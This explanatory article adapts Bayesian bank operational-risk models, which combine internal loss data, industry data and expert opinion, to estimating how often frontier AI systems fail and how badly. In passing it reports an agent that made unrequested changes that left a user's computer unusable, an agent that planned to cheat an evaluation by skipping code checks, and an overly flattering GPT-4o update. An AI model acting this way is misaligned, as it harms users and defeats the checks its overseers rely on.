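# Estimating the frequency and severity of frontier AI failures with the Bayesian methods of bank operational risk

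## How banks estimate operational losses and what an AI incident record is

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. Examples include a payment sent to the wrong account, an embezzlement, a crashed trading system and a flooded branch. Losses from a borrower's default or a fall in bond prices are not included. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes the international rules for bank capital, sets the current definition in its standard *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA means risk-weighted assets). The definition covers fines and legal settlements but excludes strategic and reputational damage.

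In the 2000s many banks began to estimate operational losses statistically to work out how much capital they needed to survive a very bad year. Regulators have since stopped accepting banks' own models for that purpose, though insurers still use the method. Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, now face a similar problem. They see many small failures and few large ones, but still need to estimate the risk of the large ones.

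### The number of events and the size of each

The method is the loss distribution approach, in which a bank first sorts its events into risk cells. Each cell covers one category of event in one line of activity, such as external fraud in retail banking. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, count 56 cells under the rules of the time, from eight business lines and seven event types. The current standard still has the seven event types, and its examples include "model errors" and "model / system misoperation", so a bank can already classify a loss caused by a faulty AI model.

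Within a cell the bank models two things separately. Frequency is the number of events in a year, $N$. Severity is the size of the loss from one event, $X$. The loss for the year is the sum

$$L = X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_N,$$

and nobody knows in advance either how many terms it has or how large they are. For $N$ the usual choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently at a steady average rate $\lambda$. It gives a year with exactly $k$ events the probability

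$$P(N=k) = e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

The standard model also assumes that the severities are independent of each other and of $N$.

A small example with invented figures can be worked out by hand. It uses a cell that averages two events a year and has three possible loss sizes.

| Loss size | Share of events | Events per year | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 80% | 1.6 | €16,000 |
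| €100,000 | 18% | 0.36 | €36,000 |
| €5,000,000 | 2% | 0.04 | €200,000 |
| All | 100% | 2 | €252,000 |

With $\lambda = 2$, a year has a 13.5% probability of no events and a 27% probability of exactly two. If those two are one small loss and one medium loss, $L$ is €110,000. The average over all years is €252,000, but hardly any year has a total near that. The €5 million loss occurs on average once in 25 years and accounts for 79% of the average annual cost. The 96 years out of 100 without such a loss cost €52,000 on average.

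Capital has to cover bad years, so banks look at value at risk, the loss that a year will not exceed with a stated probability. In this cell the 95% value at risk is €230,000, which is below the average loss. The 99.9% value at risk is €5.3 million, made up of one large loss and €300,000 of smaller ones. The average depends heavily on the 2% in the third row. If that were 1%, with the difference added to the small losses, the average would drop to about €152,000. Ten years of records would barely help the bank tell the two cases apart, since it would expect 0.4 large losses at 2% and 0.2 at 1%.

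Statisticians call this pattern, in which rare, very large events make up much of the total, a heavy tail. The tail can be even heavier than in the example. In the Pareto distribution, a common model for losses above a high threshold, the average loss is infinite for some values of the tail parameter.

Frequency also depends on exposure, the amount of activity in which a failure could occur. A bank that handles twice as many transactions should expect roughly twice as many transaction errors. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) therefore multiplies the rate by a scale factor, such as gross income or the number of transactions or staff.

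### Why one bank's record is not enough

Real losses are at least as lopsided as the invented ones. For the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), 119 banks reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion. The twenty largest losses accounted for 29.5% of the total value. At the typical bank, about 91% of losses were below €20,000, and all banks had few losses of €10 million or more. Most of the banks (69) had between three and five years of stable data. A recent and much smaller survey shows a similar pattern. Central Banking's *Op risk incidents average over 100 a year among central banks* reports an average of 111 incidents in twelve months across 31 institutions, with 3.8 of them severe.

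If the bank has five years of records for the invented cell, there is an 82% chance that they contain no €5 million loss. A bank that averaged a record without one would estimate the yearly loss at around €52,000, about a fifth of the true average. A short record can also make the estimate too high. Shevchenko and Wüthrich give the example of an event with a true rate of one in 100 years that occurs within the first two years of data collection. The raw estimate is then one every two years, far above the true rate, but the bank would be foolish to ignore the event.

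So banks use three sources. Internal data, the bank's own record, are the most relevant and the scarcest because they cover only its own processes and controls. They are also backward-looking, so if the bank introduced a new control last month, its old losses cannot reflect it.

External data are the losses of other banks, and they include large events that a single bank has avoided by luck. ORX, an association through which financial firms share loss records, based its *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026) on a database of 1,292,110 events and €674 billion in gross losses. External data fit any one bank imperfectly because other banks have different volumes and recording thresholds. The data also usually omit firms that collapsed, whose losses may be the most instructive.

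Expert opinion mostly comes from scenario workshops, in which staff estimate how often something might go wrong and how much it would cost. Experts can allow for the new control, or for a kind of fraud that has not happened yet. But their numbers are subjective. Kemp, Krischanitz and colleagues (2025) warn in *Actuaries and Operational Risk Management* that different people may interpret a word like "extreme" differently. Banks have still relied heavily on these judgements. In the 2009 figures, many banks had about twenty times as many scenarios above €10 million as actual losses of that size. The typical bank's scenarios implied a loss above €194 million once in 1,000 years, which no bank could check against its own history.

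For a long time, banks combined the three sources by judgment. A bank might average its internal rate with the external one, using a weight that an expert had picked. With Bayesian inference, the bank calculates that weight instead.

### How an estimate moves from the prior to the data

Bayesian methods treat the unknown rate $\lambda$ as having a probability distribution. The prior is this distribution before a particular set of data is taken into account, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data at each possible $\lambda$.

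For Poisson counts the convenient prior is the gamma distribution, a flexible family over positive numbers with a shape $\alpha$, a scale $\beta$ and a mean of $\alpha\beta$. It is convenient because the posterior is a gamma distribution too. After $n$ years with counts $N_1, \dots, N_n$, the shape becomes $\alpha + \sum N_i$ and the scale becomes $\beta/(1+n\beta)$. The new estimate of the rate, the posterior mean, is

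$$\frac{\alpha + \sum N_i}{1/\beta + n} = w\,\bar N + (1-w)\,\alpha\beta, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + 1/\beta}.$$

On the left-hand side, the prior acts like an earlier record of $1/\beta$ years in which $\alpha$ events occurred, and the bank adds its own years and events to that record. On the right, $\bar N$ is the bank's average number of events per year, and $w$ is the credibility weight, the share of the estimate that comes from the data.

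Shevchenko and Wüthrich work through a case. An expert expects 0.5 events a year and gives a two-thirds probability that the true rate lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A gamma distribution with $\alpha \approx 3.41$ and $\beta \approx 0.147$ fits that opinion, which makes it worth about 6.8 years of observation. They then simulated fifteen years of events from a true rate of 0.6, so the expert starts out somewhat wrong. The formula gives these estimates along the way:

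| Years observed | Events so far | Plain average | Weight on the data | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 13% | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 23% | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 37% | 0.32 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 54% | 0.43 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 64% | 0.55 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 69% | 0.61 |

With no losses in the first four years, the Bayesian estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.32, which is further from the true rate. But the plain average over the same years is zero, which is implausible. After about eight years the two estimates are close, and the prior matters less and less.

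The expert's prior matters for much longer when events are rare. Suppose the expert's prior mean of 0.01 was correct, and the one-in-100-year event struck within two years. If the expert's opinion carries the weight of 100 years of observation ($\alpha = 1$), the posterior mean is $2/102$, or one event in 51 years. If it carries the weight of only ten years ($\alpha = 0.1$), the posterior mean is $1.1/12$, or one event in about 11 years. The best guess and the data are the same in both cases, but the difference in the expert's confidence changes the estimate by a factor of nearly five. For any failure that has happened once or never, much of the work of estimating its frequency is therefore justifying that confidence.

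If the rate is per transaction, or per session with an AI system, the total number of transactions or sessions observed replaces the $n$ years. The formula combines internal data with a prior based on either expert opinion or industry data, but not both. Lambrigger and colleagues extended it to all three sources in 2007.

### What an AI record contains

Each source has a rough counterpart for AI. A developer's internal log of what its systems did corresponds to the bank's own loss record. Public incident databases correspond to shared industry data, and surveys in which specialists estimate the chance or cost of a failure correspond to the scenario workshop.

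The log is by far the richest of these. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools used, in order to find out why an agent failed. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own by browsing, running code or making purchases. Public databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack the sensitive parts, such as the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it plans and acts. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, describe two of these databases. People review each case before it enters the AI Incident Database, while the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, finds its cases in news media. A failure gets into these databases only if somebody notices it and makes it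 public, and the chance of that is the reporting probability. Incomplete records were also a concern in the Basel Committee's bank data, but a bank's loss passes through its accounts, whereas a harmful conversation may leave no trace outside the developer's servers.

What counts as an event is also less settled than in banking. The most widely shared definitions come from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which separates actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which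 are events that could have ended in an incident but did not, and circumstances such as a security hole that no attacker has yet found.

Reporting systems differ in how far a risk must have materialised before they record it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats this as one of seven design choices for such a system. The choice affects the loss model because an incident adds one to $N$ and has a severity, while a near miss has a severity of zero. A database that includes "harms or near harms", as the AI Incident Database does, will overstate the frequency of harm and understate its average severity unless the analyst first separates the two.

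A test result is not usually an incident. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made changes nobody had asked for and left the machine unusable. That happened in use and caused a loss. They also mention an OpenAI agent that planned, during an evaluation, to cheat by skipping the checks on its code, which caused no loss. Evaluators often pick situations in which they suspect a model will fail, so 5 failures in 100 tests do not mean 5 in 100 ordinary sessions. Converting one rate to the other requires knowing how often the same situations arise in ordinary use. A test can still be an incident if, for example, it damages an outsider's system, because the OECD definition covers development as well as use.

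Estimating frequency also requires a definition of one event. Under the Basel rules, banks group all losses with a common root cause, so a data breach that leads to fraud against many customers is a single event. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering to users. Under the banking rule, that is one event, with a severity summed over everyone it affected. Counting by conversation would instead give a vast number of small events with the same total harm. But the Poisson model assumes that events arrive independently, and conversations with the same faulty model do not fail independently.

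To estimate how often and how badly frontier AI systems fail, the three-way combination would need, at a minimum, a log, databases and surveys that refer to the same kind of event, with a known exposure for each count. The three sources would also need a common unit of harm, which for banks has always been money.

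## The 2007 model that combines internal data, industry data and expert opinion

With the two-source formula of Shevchenko and Wüthrich, a bank could fit the prior to other banks' losses and leave out its experts' opinions. Or it could ask the experts for a prior after they had seen the industry data, but then nobody could tell how much that data had influenced the prior.

*A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) combines internal data, industry data and expert opinion. Credibility theory is the part of insurance mathematics used to decide how much weight to give one policyholder's record against the record of the whole group. The model applies it at three levels: the risk cell, the bank and the industry. The estimate for a cell is a weighted average of the cell's own record and the bank's average over all its cells,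 and the bank's average is in turn a weighted average of its own record and the industry's. Experts supply only scaling factors, for example that one cell should see twice as many large losses as another. The model treats these factors as exact, so in a cell with almost no data, doubling the factor nearly doubles the estimate, even if the expert is very unsure of it.

Lambrigger and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the toy model, warned that for this reason the toy model can be too sensitive to expert opinion. Their own model, from later in 2007, treats an expert's statement as data, a measurement of the true rate that contains some error. If the error is large, the statement has little effect on the estimate.

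### Three sources and one unknown rate

The unknown is $\lambda$, one firm's true number of events per year for each unit of exposure.

The model uses industry data to set the prior, treating the firms' values of $\lambda$ as independent draws from one gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$ and scale $\beta$. Fitting that distribution requires each firm's event count and exposure. In an invented example, four firms with 100 units of exposure each report 20, 50, 50 and 80 events. Their rates have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.06. If the firms were identical, chance alone would produce a variance of 0.005 (the mean rate divided by the exposure), leaving 0.055 for real differences between them. The gamma distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.055 has $\alpha = 0.5^2/0.055 \approx 4.5$ and $\beta = 0.055/0.5 = 0.11$. If the firms had reported 48, 50, 50 and 52 events, chance would explain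 all of the variation, and the prior would shrink to a single point at 0.5.

Four firms are too few to estimate a variance precisely, and an industry may have no usable data. In such cases, Lambrigger and colleagues would accept a prior from a "super expert" who has an overview of all the firms.

The internal data are the firm's yearly event counts. Given $\lambda$, each count follows a Poisson distribution with mean $V\lambda$, where $V$ is the firm's exposure.

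Each of $M$ experts gives an estimate $\vartheta$ of $\lambda$, which the model treats as a draw from a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda$ and shape $\xi$. The parameter $\xi$ measures the experts' precision. An expert's typical relative error (the coefficient of variation) is $1/\sqrt{\xi}$, so $\xi = 4$ means an error of about 50% and $\xi = 100$ an error of about 10%. With two or more experts, the bank can estimate $\xi$ by dividing the mean of their estimates by the standard deviation and squaring the result. In insurance, the regulator often sets $\xi$ instead (Shevchenko and Peters, 2013, *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II*). The regulator's figure is a lower bound on the experts' uncertainty, so a firm cannot claim that its experts are more precise.

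Bayes' theorem then multiplies three terms:

$$\text{posterior}(\lambda) \;\propto\; \text{prior}(\lambda)\times P(\text{counts}\mid\lambda)\times p(\text{opinions}\mid\lambda).$$

The last two terms can be written separately only if counts and opinions are independent given $\lambda$. Counts and opinions may still be correlated across firms, since a firm with a high $\lambda$ should have both many events and worried experts. But given $\lambda$, the experts' errors must be unrelated to the chance variation in the counts. Lambrigger and colleagues call this reasonable if the experts form their opinions without regard to the observed data.

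### The posterior for frequency

Only the parts of each term that contain $\lambda$ matter, because constant factors cancel when the analyst scales the total probability to one. The prior contributes $\lambda^{\alpha-1}e^{-\lambda/\beta}$, and $n$ years of counts contribute $\lambda^{\sum N_i}e^{-nV\lambda}$. One opinion has the density

$$\frac{(\xi/\lambda)^{\xi}}{\Gamma(\xi)}\,\vartheta^{\xi-1}e^{-\xi\vartheta/\lambda}.$$

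Here $\vartheta$ is a number the bank already has, so what remains is $\lambda^{-\xi}e^{-\xi\vartheta/\lambda}$. For $M$ opinions with an average of $\bar\vartheta$ this becomes $\lambda^{-M\xi}e^{-M\xi\bar\vartheta/\lambda}$. The product of all three is

$$\hat\pi(\lambda)\;\propto\;\lambda^{\nu}\,e^{-\omega\lambda-\phi/\lambda},$$

$$\nu=\alpha-1-M\xi+\sum N_i,\qquad \omega=nV+\frac1\beta,\qquad \phi=M\xi\bar\vartheta.$$

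This is the generalised inverse Gaussian distribution. Without experts, $M$ and $\phi$ are zero and it turns back into the gamma posterior of the two-source model. Its mean, which serves as the new estimate of the rate, is

$$E[\lambda]=\frac{z}{2\omega}\cdot\frac{K_{\nu+2}(z)}{K_{\nu+1}(z)},\qquad z=2\sqrt{\omega\phi},$$

where $K$ is the modified Bessel function, available in any statistics package. The most probable value has a simpler formula, $(\nu+\sqrt{\nu^2+4\omega\phi})/2\omega$, but it is lower than the mean, and noticeably so when data are scarce.

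Updating is easy. When a new year brings $N_{n+1}$ events, the bank changes two of the three parameters:

$$\nu\to\nu+N_{n+1},\qquad \omega\to\omega+V,\qquad \phi\to\phi.$$

A year without losses leaves $\nu$ unchanged but raises $\omega$, which lowers the estimate. If the bank consults another expert, it subtracts $\xi$ from $\nu$ and adds $\xi\vartheta$ to $\phi$.

On a logarithmic scale, an expert opinion with precision $\xi$ carries about as much information about $\lambda$ as a record in which the firm expects $\xi$ events. The opinion of an expert who is typically 50% off therefore carries about as much information as four events, and the prior about as much as $\alpha$ events. At a rate of 0.6 events a year, four events are nearly seven years of data, but the same opinion would hardly change an estimate based on thousands of events.

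### Fifteen years of counts

The example in the 2007 paper extends the earlier two-source example. The same prior ($\alpha\approx3.41$, $\beta\approx0.147$, mean 0.5) now represents the industry. The bank's true rate is 0.6, slightly worse than average. Its one expert estimates the rate at 0.7, with $\xi=4$, and exposure is constant at $V=1$. The simulated counts for the fifteen years are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 0.

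At the start, $\nu=3.41-1-4=-1.59$, $\omega=6.81$ and $\phi=4\times0.7=2.8$. Four years without an event raise $\omega$ to 10.81 and leave $\nu$ and $\phi$ unchanged. After fifteen years and ten events, $\nu$ is 8.41 and $\omega$ is 21.81. The last column shows a variant, also from the paper, in which the expert is too optimistic and estimates 0.4.

| Years | Events so far | Internal data alone | Prior and data | All three, expert says 0.7 | All three, expert says 0.4 |
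|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The expert's opinion helps most after four years, when the bank has still recorded no events. The estimate from all three sources is then 0.50, which is closer to the true rate of 0.6 than the estimate of 0.32 without the expert. By year 15, the estimate without the expert is the closest of all, though the differences are small.

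Lambrigger and colleagues take the variant as evidence that even a wrong expert improves the estimate when data are few. That is true in the early years, but partly by luck. At the true rate of 0.6, a run of four empty years has a probability of only 9%. Those years had pushed the two-source estimate below the expert's 0.4, so adding the expert's opinion moved the estimate closer to the true rate even though 0.4 is too low. By year 8 the opinion makes almost no difference, and by year 12 the estimate is more accurate without it (0.55) than with it (0.52).

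No estimate has a smaller mean squared error than the posterior mean, averaged over all the firms, records and opinions that the model could generate. This guarantee holds only if the model describes how those firms, records and opinions really arise.

In the first row, an expert who says 0.7 raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.63, while one who says 0.4 lowers it only to 0.48. Even an expert who agrees exactly with the industry mean of 0.5 raises the estimate to about 0.54. This happens because the model assumes that an expert's error is proportional to the true rate. If the true rate is 0.9, experts' answers vary widely and one of them may well be 0.5, but if it is 0.1, their answers stay close to 0.1 and an answer of 0.5 is almost impossible. An opinion is therefore stronger evidence against low rates than against high ones. Erring upward is prudent in a safety estimate, but this bias comes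 from a choice made for mathematical convenience, and anyone who uses the formula with a single vague expert should be aware of it.

A bank also needs a probability distribution for next year's number of events. Because $\lambda$ is uncertain, this distribution is wider than a Poisson distribution with the estimated rate. In the two-source case, Shevchenko and Peters give it as a negative binomial. Under the industry prior alone, the chance of three or more events next year is 2.2%. A Poisson distribution with the prior mean of 0.5 gives 1.4%, about a third too low.

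### When one source takes over

Lambrigger and colleagues check the formula by pushing each source to its extreme.

As years of data accumulate, the estimate converges on the true rate, and the prior and the expert lose their influence. If the expert's stated error shrinks to zero instead, the estimate converges on the expert's figure. In the example, an expert who says 0.7 with a claimed error of 5% ($\xi=400$) holds the estimate at 0.69 after four years without an event. The formula includes no check for overconfidence, which is a good reason for a regulator to set a minimum for the stated error.

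If an expert's error is very large, the opinion gets almost no weight and the estimate reduces to the two-source formula, with a weight of $nV/(nV+1/\beta)$ on the data. If all firms in the industry have the same rate, the prior has no spread and the estimate stays at the industry mean, whatever the firm's record or its experts suggest. The four firms that report 48, 50, 50 and 52 events are an example. An analyst who wrongly concludes that all firms have the same rate will in effect ignore each firm's own record.

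In the remaining case, the number of experts grows without limit and their average should converge on the true rate. The paper itself questions this case. Experts in the same bank read the same reports and tend to err in the same direction, so adding more of them doesn't remove the error they share.

If the example had three experts who said 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average would still be 0.7. Their standard deviation is 0.2, so the estimate of $\xi$ is $(0.7/0.2)^2\approx12$, and together their opinions carry as much weight as about 37 events. After the four years without an event, the combined estimate is 0.65, against 0.50 with the single expert. This conclusion is right if the three worked independently, but if they all drew on one internal memo, the bank has counted the memo three times and mistaken their agreement for accuracy.

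### The size of a loss: the lognormal model

The method can combine the same three sources to estimate severity, using a lognormal distribution for losses. The logarithm of a loss then follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the median loss is $e^\mu$. The bank treats $\sigma$ as known and estimates $\mu$.

Industry data give a normal prior for $\mu$ with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The bank has $k$ losses of its own, and $M$ experts state values for $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $s$. The posterior is normal again, and its mean is a plain weighted average:

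$$\hat\mu = w_1\,\mu_0+w_2\,\overline{\ln X}+w_3\,\bar\vartheta,$$

$$w_1=\frac{\hat\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{k\,\hat\sigma^2}{\sigma^2},\qquad w_3=\frac{M\,\hat\sigma^2}{s^2},\qquad \frac{1}{\hat\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}+\frac{k}{\sigma^2}+\frac{M}{s^2}.$$

These three credibility weights add up to one. Each source's weight is proportional to its precision, which is one divided by its variance.

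In an invented example, $\sigma=2$, $\sigma_0=1$, and the bank has five losses and one expert with $s=1$. The precisions are 1 for the industry, $5/4$ for the bank's own losses and 1 for the expert, which gives weights of 31%, 38% and 31%. If the typical loss is €50,000 in the industry, €20,000 in the bank's own record and €100,000 in the expert's view, the combined median is about €43,500. The bank's five losses get only slightly more weight than one expert because individual losses vary so widely.

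Shevchenko and Peters describe an older rule of thumb that also weights each estimate in proportion to its precision, which minimizes the variance of the combined estimate. The rule assumes that every source gives an unbiased estimate of the same quantity, and they find this questionable for external data because those losses come from other banks. In the Bayesian model, $\sigma_0$ describes how much firms really differ from one another, and the industry figure gets less weight as $\sigma_0$ increases.

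The model's weak point is that it treats $\sigma$ as known, although the average loss depends heavily on it. The average loss in a lognormal model is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, which is 7.4 times the median for $\sigma=2$, or about €320,000 in this example, and 22.8 times the median for $\sigma=2.5$. This modest increase in $\sigma$ triples the average loss, yet the model uses the three-way weighting only to estimate $\mu$. Lambrigger and colleagues acknowledge that in practice $\sigma$ is usually an ad hoc figure based on expert opinion alone. A bank can put a prior on $\sigma$ as well, but the three-source model then has no general formula for the posterior, so the bank has to compute it by simulation.

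### The Pareto model and the infinite average

Large losses often have a heavier tail than the lognormal model allows. The Pareto model covers only losses above a threshold $L$ and has a single unknown, the tail index $\gamma$:

$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{x}{L}\right)^{-\gamma},\qquad x\ge L.$$

A low $\gamma$ means a heavy tail. One loss in 16 is more than twice the threshold when $\gamma=4$, compared with one in two when $\gamma=1$.

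With a gamma prior from the industry and gamma-distributed opinions about $\gamma$, the posterior is once more a generalised inverse Gaussian distribution, with

$$\nu=\alpha-1-M\xi+k,\qquad \omega=\frac1\beta+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{X_i}{L},\qquad \phi=M\xi\bar\vartheta.$$

Each new loss $x$ above the threshold $L$ adds one to $\nu$ and $\ln(x/L)$ to $\omega$. A loss just above $L$ adds almost nothing to $\omega$ and so makes the estimated tail thinner, while a very large loss makes it heavier.

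In the paper's example, the true index is 4. The industry prior has a mean of 4.5 and one expert estimates 3.5, both with a relative uncertainty of 50%. The first three losses are small (1.17, 1.29 and 1.00 times the threshold), and the estimate from these losses alone is about 7.3. It falls to 4.7 after the fourth loss and to 2.7 after the fifth, which is 2.66 times the threshold. The estimate from all three sources is 4.8 after the third loss, 4.3 after the fourth, 3.4 after the fifth and 3.9 after the fifteenth.

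Bühlmann and colleagues show the same steadying effect across a whole bank. They simulate ten risk cells, each with ten losses above $1 million. The tail indices range from 1.3 to 7.0 when estimated separately. The cell with the lowest index has a loss of $9 million, while the one with the highest has no loss above $1.6 million. Pulling each cell's estimate towards the bank's average, and the bank's average towards the industry's, narrows the range to between 2.5 and 5.1.

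For the cell with the $9 million loss, the correction lowers the average large loss implied by the index from about $4.6 million to $1.6 million. The cell's ten recorded losses average $2.6 million. The correction removes noise if the cell is like the others, but understates its risk if the cell is more dangerous. Ten losses are too few to tell which is true, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the cells are comparable.

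The average loss in the Pareto model is $L\gamma/(\gamma-1)$ when $\gamma$ is above 1 and infinite when $\gamma$ is 1 or below. When $\gamma=1$, for example, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, so losses between €1 million and €10 million add as much to the average as losses between €10 million and €100 million. Each further tenfold range adds the same amount, and there are infinitely many of them, so the average is infinite. A bank with such losses would see its historical average keep rising for as long as it kept records, with a jump at each new extreme.

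A bank can have this problem even if its best estimate of $\gamma$ is far from 1. The gamma prior in the example has a mean of 4.5 but assigns a 1.3% probability to values of 1 or less. After fifteen losses that probability is below one in a million, but it never reaches zero, and any positive probability of an infinite average makes the overall average infinite.

Lambrigger and colleagues recommend restricting $\gamma$ to values above 1 and foresee no difficulty in doing so. But a lower limit of exactly 1 is not enough, because values just above 1 give averages so large that the overall average still diverges. Somebody has to choose a specific limit above 1. Shevchenko and Wüthrich used 2 in their own example, which keeps the average loss to at most twice the threshold, regardless of the data or the experts' opinions. A limit of 1.1 would allow eleven times the threshold. For the largest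 losses, this seemingly technical choice can therefore matter more than all three sources of information.

The bank then simulates its loss for the year. It draws a rate from the posterior for frequency, then a number of events from the Poisson distribution with that rate. It draws a severity parameter from the posterior for severity, then a size for each event from the severity distribution with that parameter. It adds up the sizes, repeats the procedure many thousands of times and calculates the value at risk from the simulated totals.

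A bank cannot realistically estimate extreme losses from its records alone, without a model. Shevchenko and Peters calculate that for lognormal losses with $\sigma=2$, a bank would need about 141,000 losses to estimate the 99.9% point of the severity distribution to within 10%. With 1,000 losses, the margin of error is larger than the estimate itself. The model instead extrapolates from an assumed distribution, so its extreme values are only as good as the assumption about that distribution's shape.

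### What has to be true

The formulas depend on several assumptions. Banks could defend most of them, at least roughly. Anyone applying the formulas to AI failures has to check whether the assumptions hold for each source of records.

| Assumption | Where it enters | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst knows the exposure | $V$ in the Poisson mean | If $V$ is twice the true figure, the rate per unit comes out at half |
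| The counts are complete | $N_i$ | A record that catches one event in ten leads to a tenth of the true rate, and more data only make the wrong answer look more certain |
| The parameters are stable | One $\lambda$ for all years | Old years pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies |
| Events are independent | The Poisson distribution | Ten events with one cause count as ten pieces of evidence |
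| Firms are comparable | One gamma distribution for the industry | The prior pulls the firm towards an average of firms unlike it |
| Experts are unbiased | The mean of $\vartheta$ equals $\lambda$ | More experts make the estimate more confident and no more correct |
| Experts are independent of each other and of the data | The product of the terms | The same information counts more than once |

On the last point, a bank's experts have nearly always seen its loss record. Suppose the expert in the fifteen-year example reports the bank's own average of 0.67. The estimate rises from 0.61 to 0.63, although the expert has added no information. Worse, the model becomes overconfident, because it treats the opinion as if it were four more events. Shevchenko and Peters note that when experts have seen the data, the bank needs a joint distribution for data and opinions. It would have to specify how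 the data influenced the expert, which few banks could do.

Dependence among the experts can reduce precision even more. If the errors of ten experts have a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as precise as the average of 1.8 independent experts.

Lambrigger and colleagues write that a bank cannot detect a bias that all its experts share, and that only the regulator sees enough of the market to recognise it. They would also like regulators to calculate the industry priors and give every bank the same ones, but do not expect this to happen soon. They name but do not solve the problems of errors in external databases, selective reporting, the absence of failed firms, and how to combine single cells into a total for the whole bank. Adding up the value at risk of every cell amounts to assuming that the worst years all coincide, and they say this is sometimes too conservative. Shevchenko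 and Peters warn that with heavy tails the bank's true value at risk can even exceed the sum.

A bank cannot know its risk exactly, because the rate changes as laws, markets and politics change. In the model, however, the variance of the posterior shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The paper therefore suggests a floor under the posterior variance, "say, e.g., 5%", and cites the Federal Office of Private Insurance's *Technical document on the Swiss Solvency Test* (2006) as a precedent from insurance.

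The paper does not specify what its 5% floor on uncertainty is a percentage of. If it refers to the standard deviation relative to the mean, a gamma posterior reaches the floor after about 400 events. If it refers to the variance relative to the squared mean, 20 events are enough. On the first reading, the floor would rarely affect banks, because few would collect 400 large losses in one risk cell. An AI developer that logs thousands of small failures a week would reach it within days, and from then on the floor, which is chosen by judgement, would determine the stated uncertainty.

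In *Dynamic operational risk*, Peters, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2009) call a constant yearly rate "not plausible" and replace the floor with a rate that varies at random from year to year around a long-run mean. More data then reveal the long-run mean, but next year's rate stays uncertain. The difference from a constant rate is greatest when many events are expected. With 10,000 expected events, a constant rate implies a standard deviation of 100, or 1%. If the rate typically varies by 20% from one year to the next, the standard deviation is about 2,000. The model also lets the rates of different risk cells rise and fall together, for instance when a new technology affects many of them at once. It needs an extra parameter for how much the rate varies, which a firm can only learn by observing the rate over several years.

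## What happened when banks used such models for capital

Basel II, the international capital rules that the Basel Committee first published in 2004, gave banks a strong reason to build such models. It let a bank calculate its own capital requirement for operational risk if its supervisor approved the model. Operational risk had become a separate concern after 1995, when a single trader's hidden bets bankrupted Barings, a British bank.

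Under the simplest option, a bank without its own model held capital equal to 15% of its average gross income over three years. Under the next, it held between 12% and 18% of each business line's income. The third option, the advanced measurement approach, let the bank use its own model. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, call the loss distribution approach the most widely used version of the advanced measurement approach.

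### Four inputs and a loss seen once in 1,000 years

The rules required four inputs. The first three were at least five years of the bank's own losses, losses at other banks, and scenario analysis by experts. The fourth was "business environment and internal control factors", meaning measurements such as hours of system downtime or the number of failed tests of a key control. These were supposed to change the capital figure when controls got better or worse, before the difference showed up in losses. The three-source formulas of 2007 have no separate term for this fourth input, so a bank using them would have to include it through the exposure or the expert's estimate.

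Even banks' internal records lagged further behind events than they appeared to. Banks did not settle most of the lawsuits from the 2007–08 financial crisis until 2012 or 2013. They usually set money aside for a case only a few weeks before settling, so that the other side wouldn't learn what they expected to pay. A five-year record could therefore miss the largest losses arising from events in those years.

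The model had to estimate the 99.9% value at risk over one year, the loss that a bank would exceed once in 1,000 years on average. The Committee took this level from its credit-risk rules to hold both risks to a comparable standard. It had set the credit-risk level high partly to allow for errors in banks' models. When losses are heavy-tailed, however, a higher level also increases the error in the estimate, which offsets part of this allowance.

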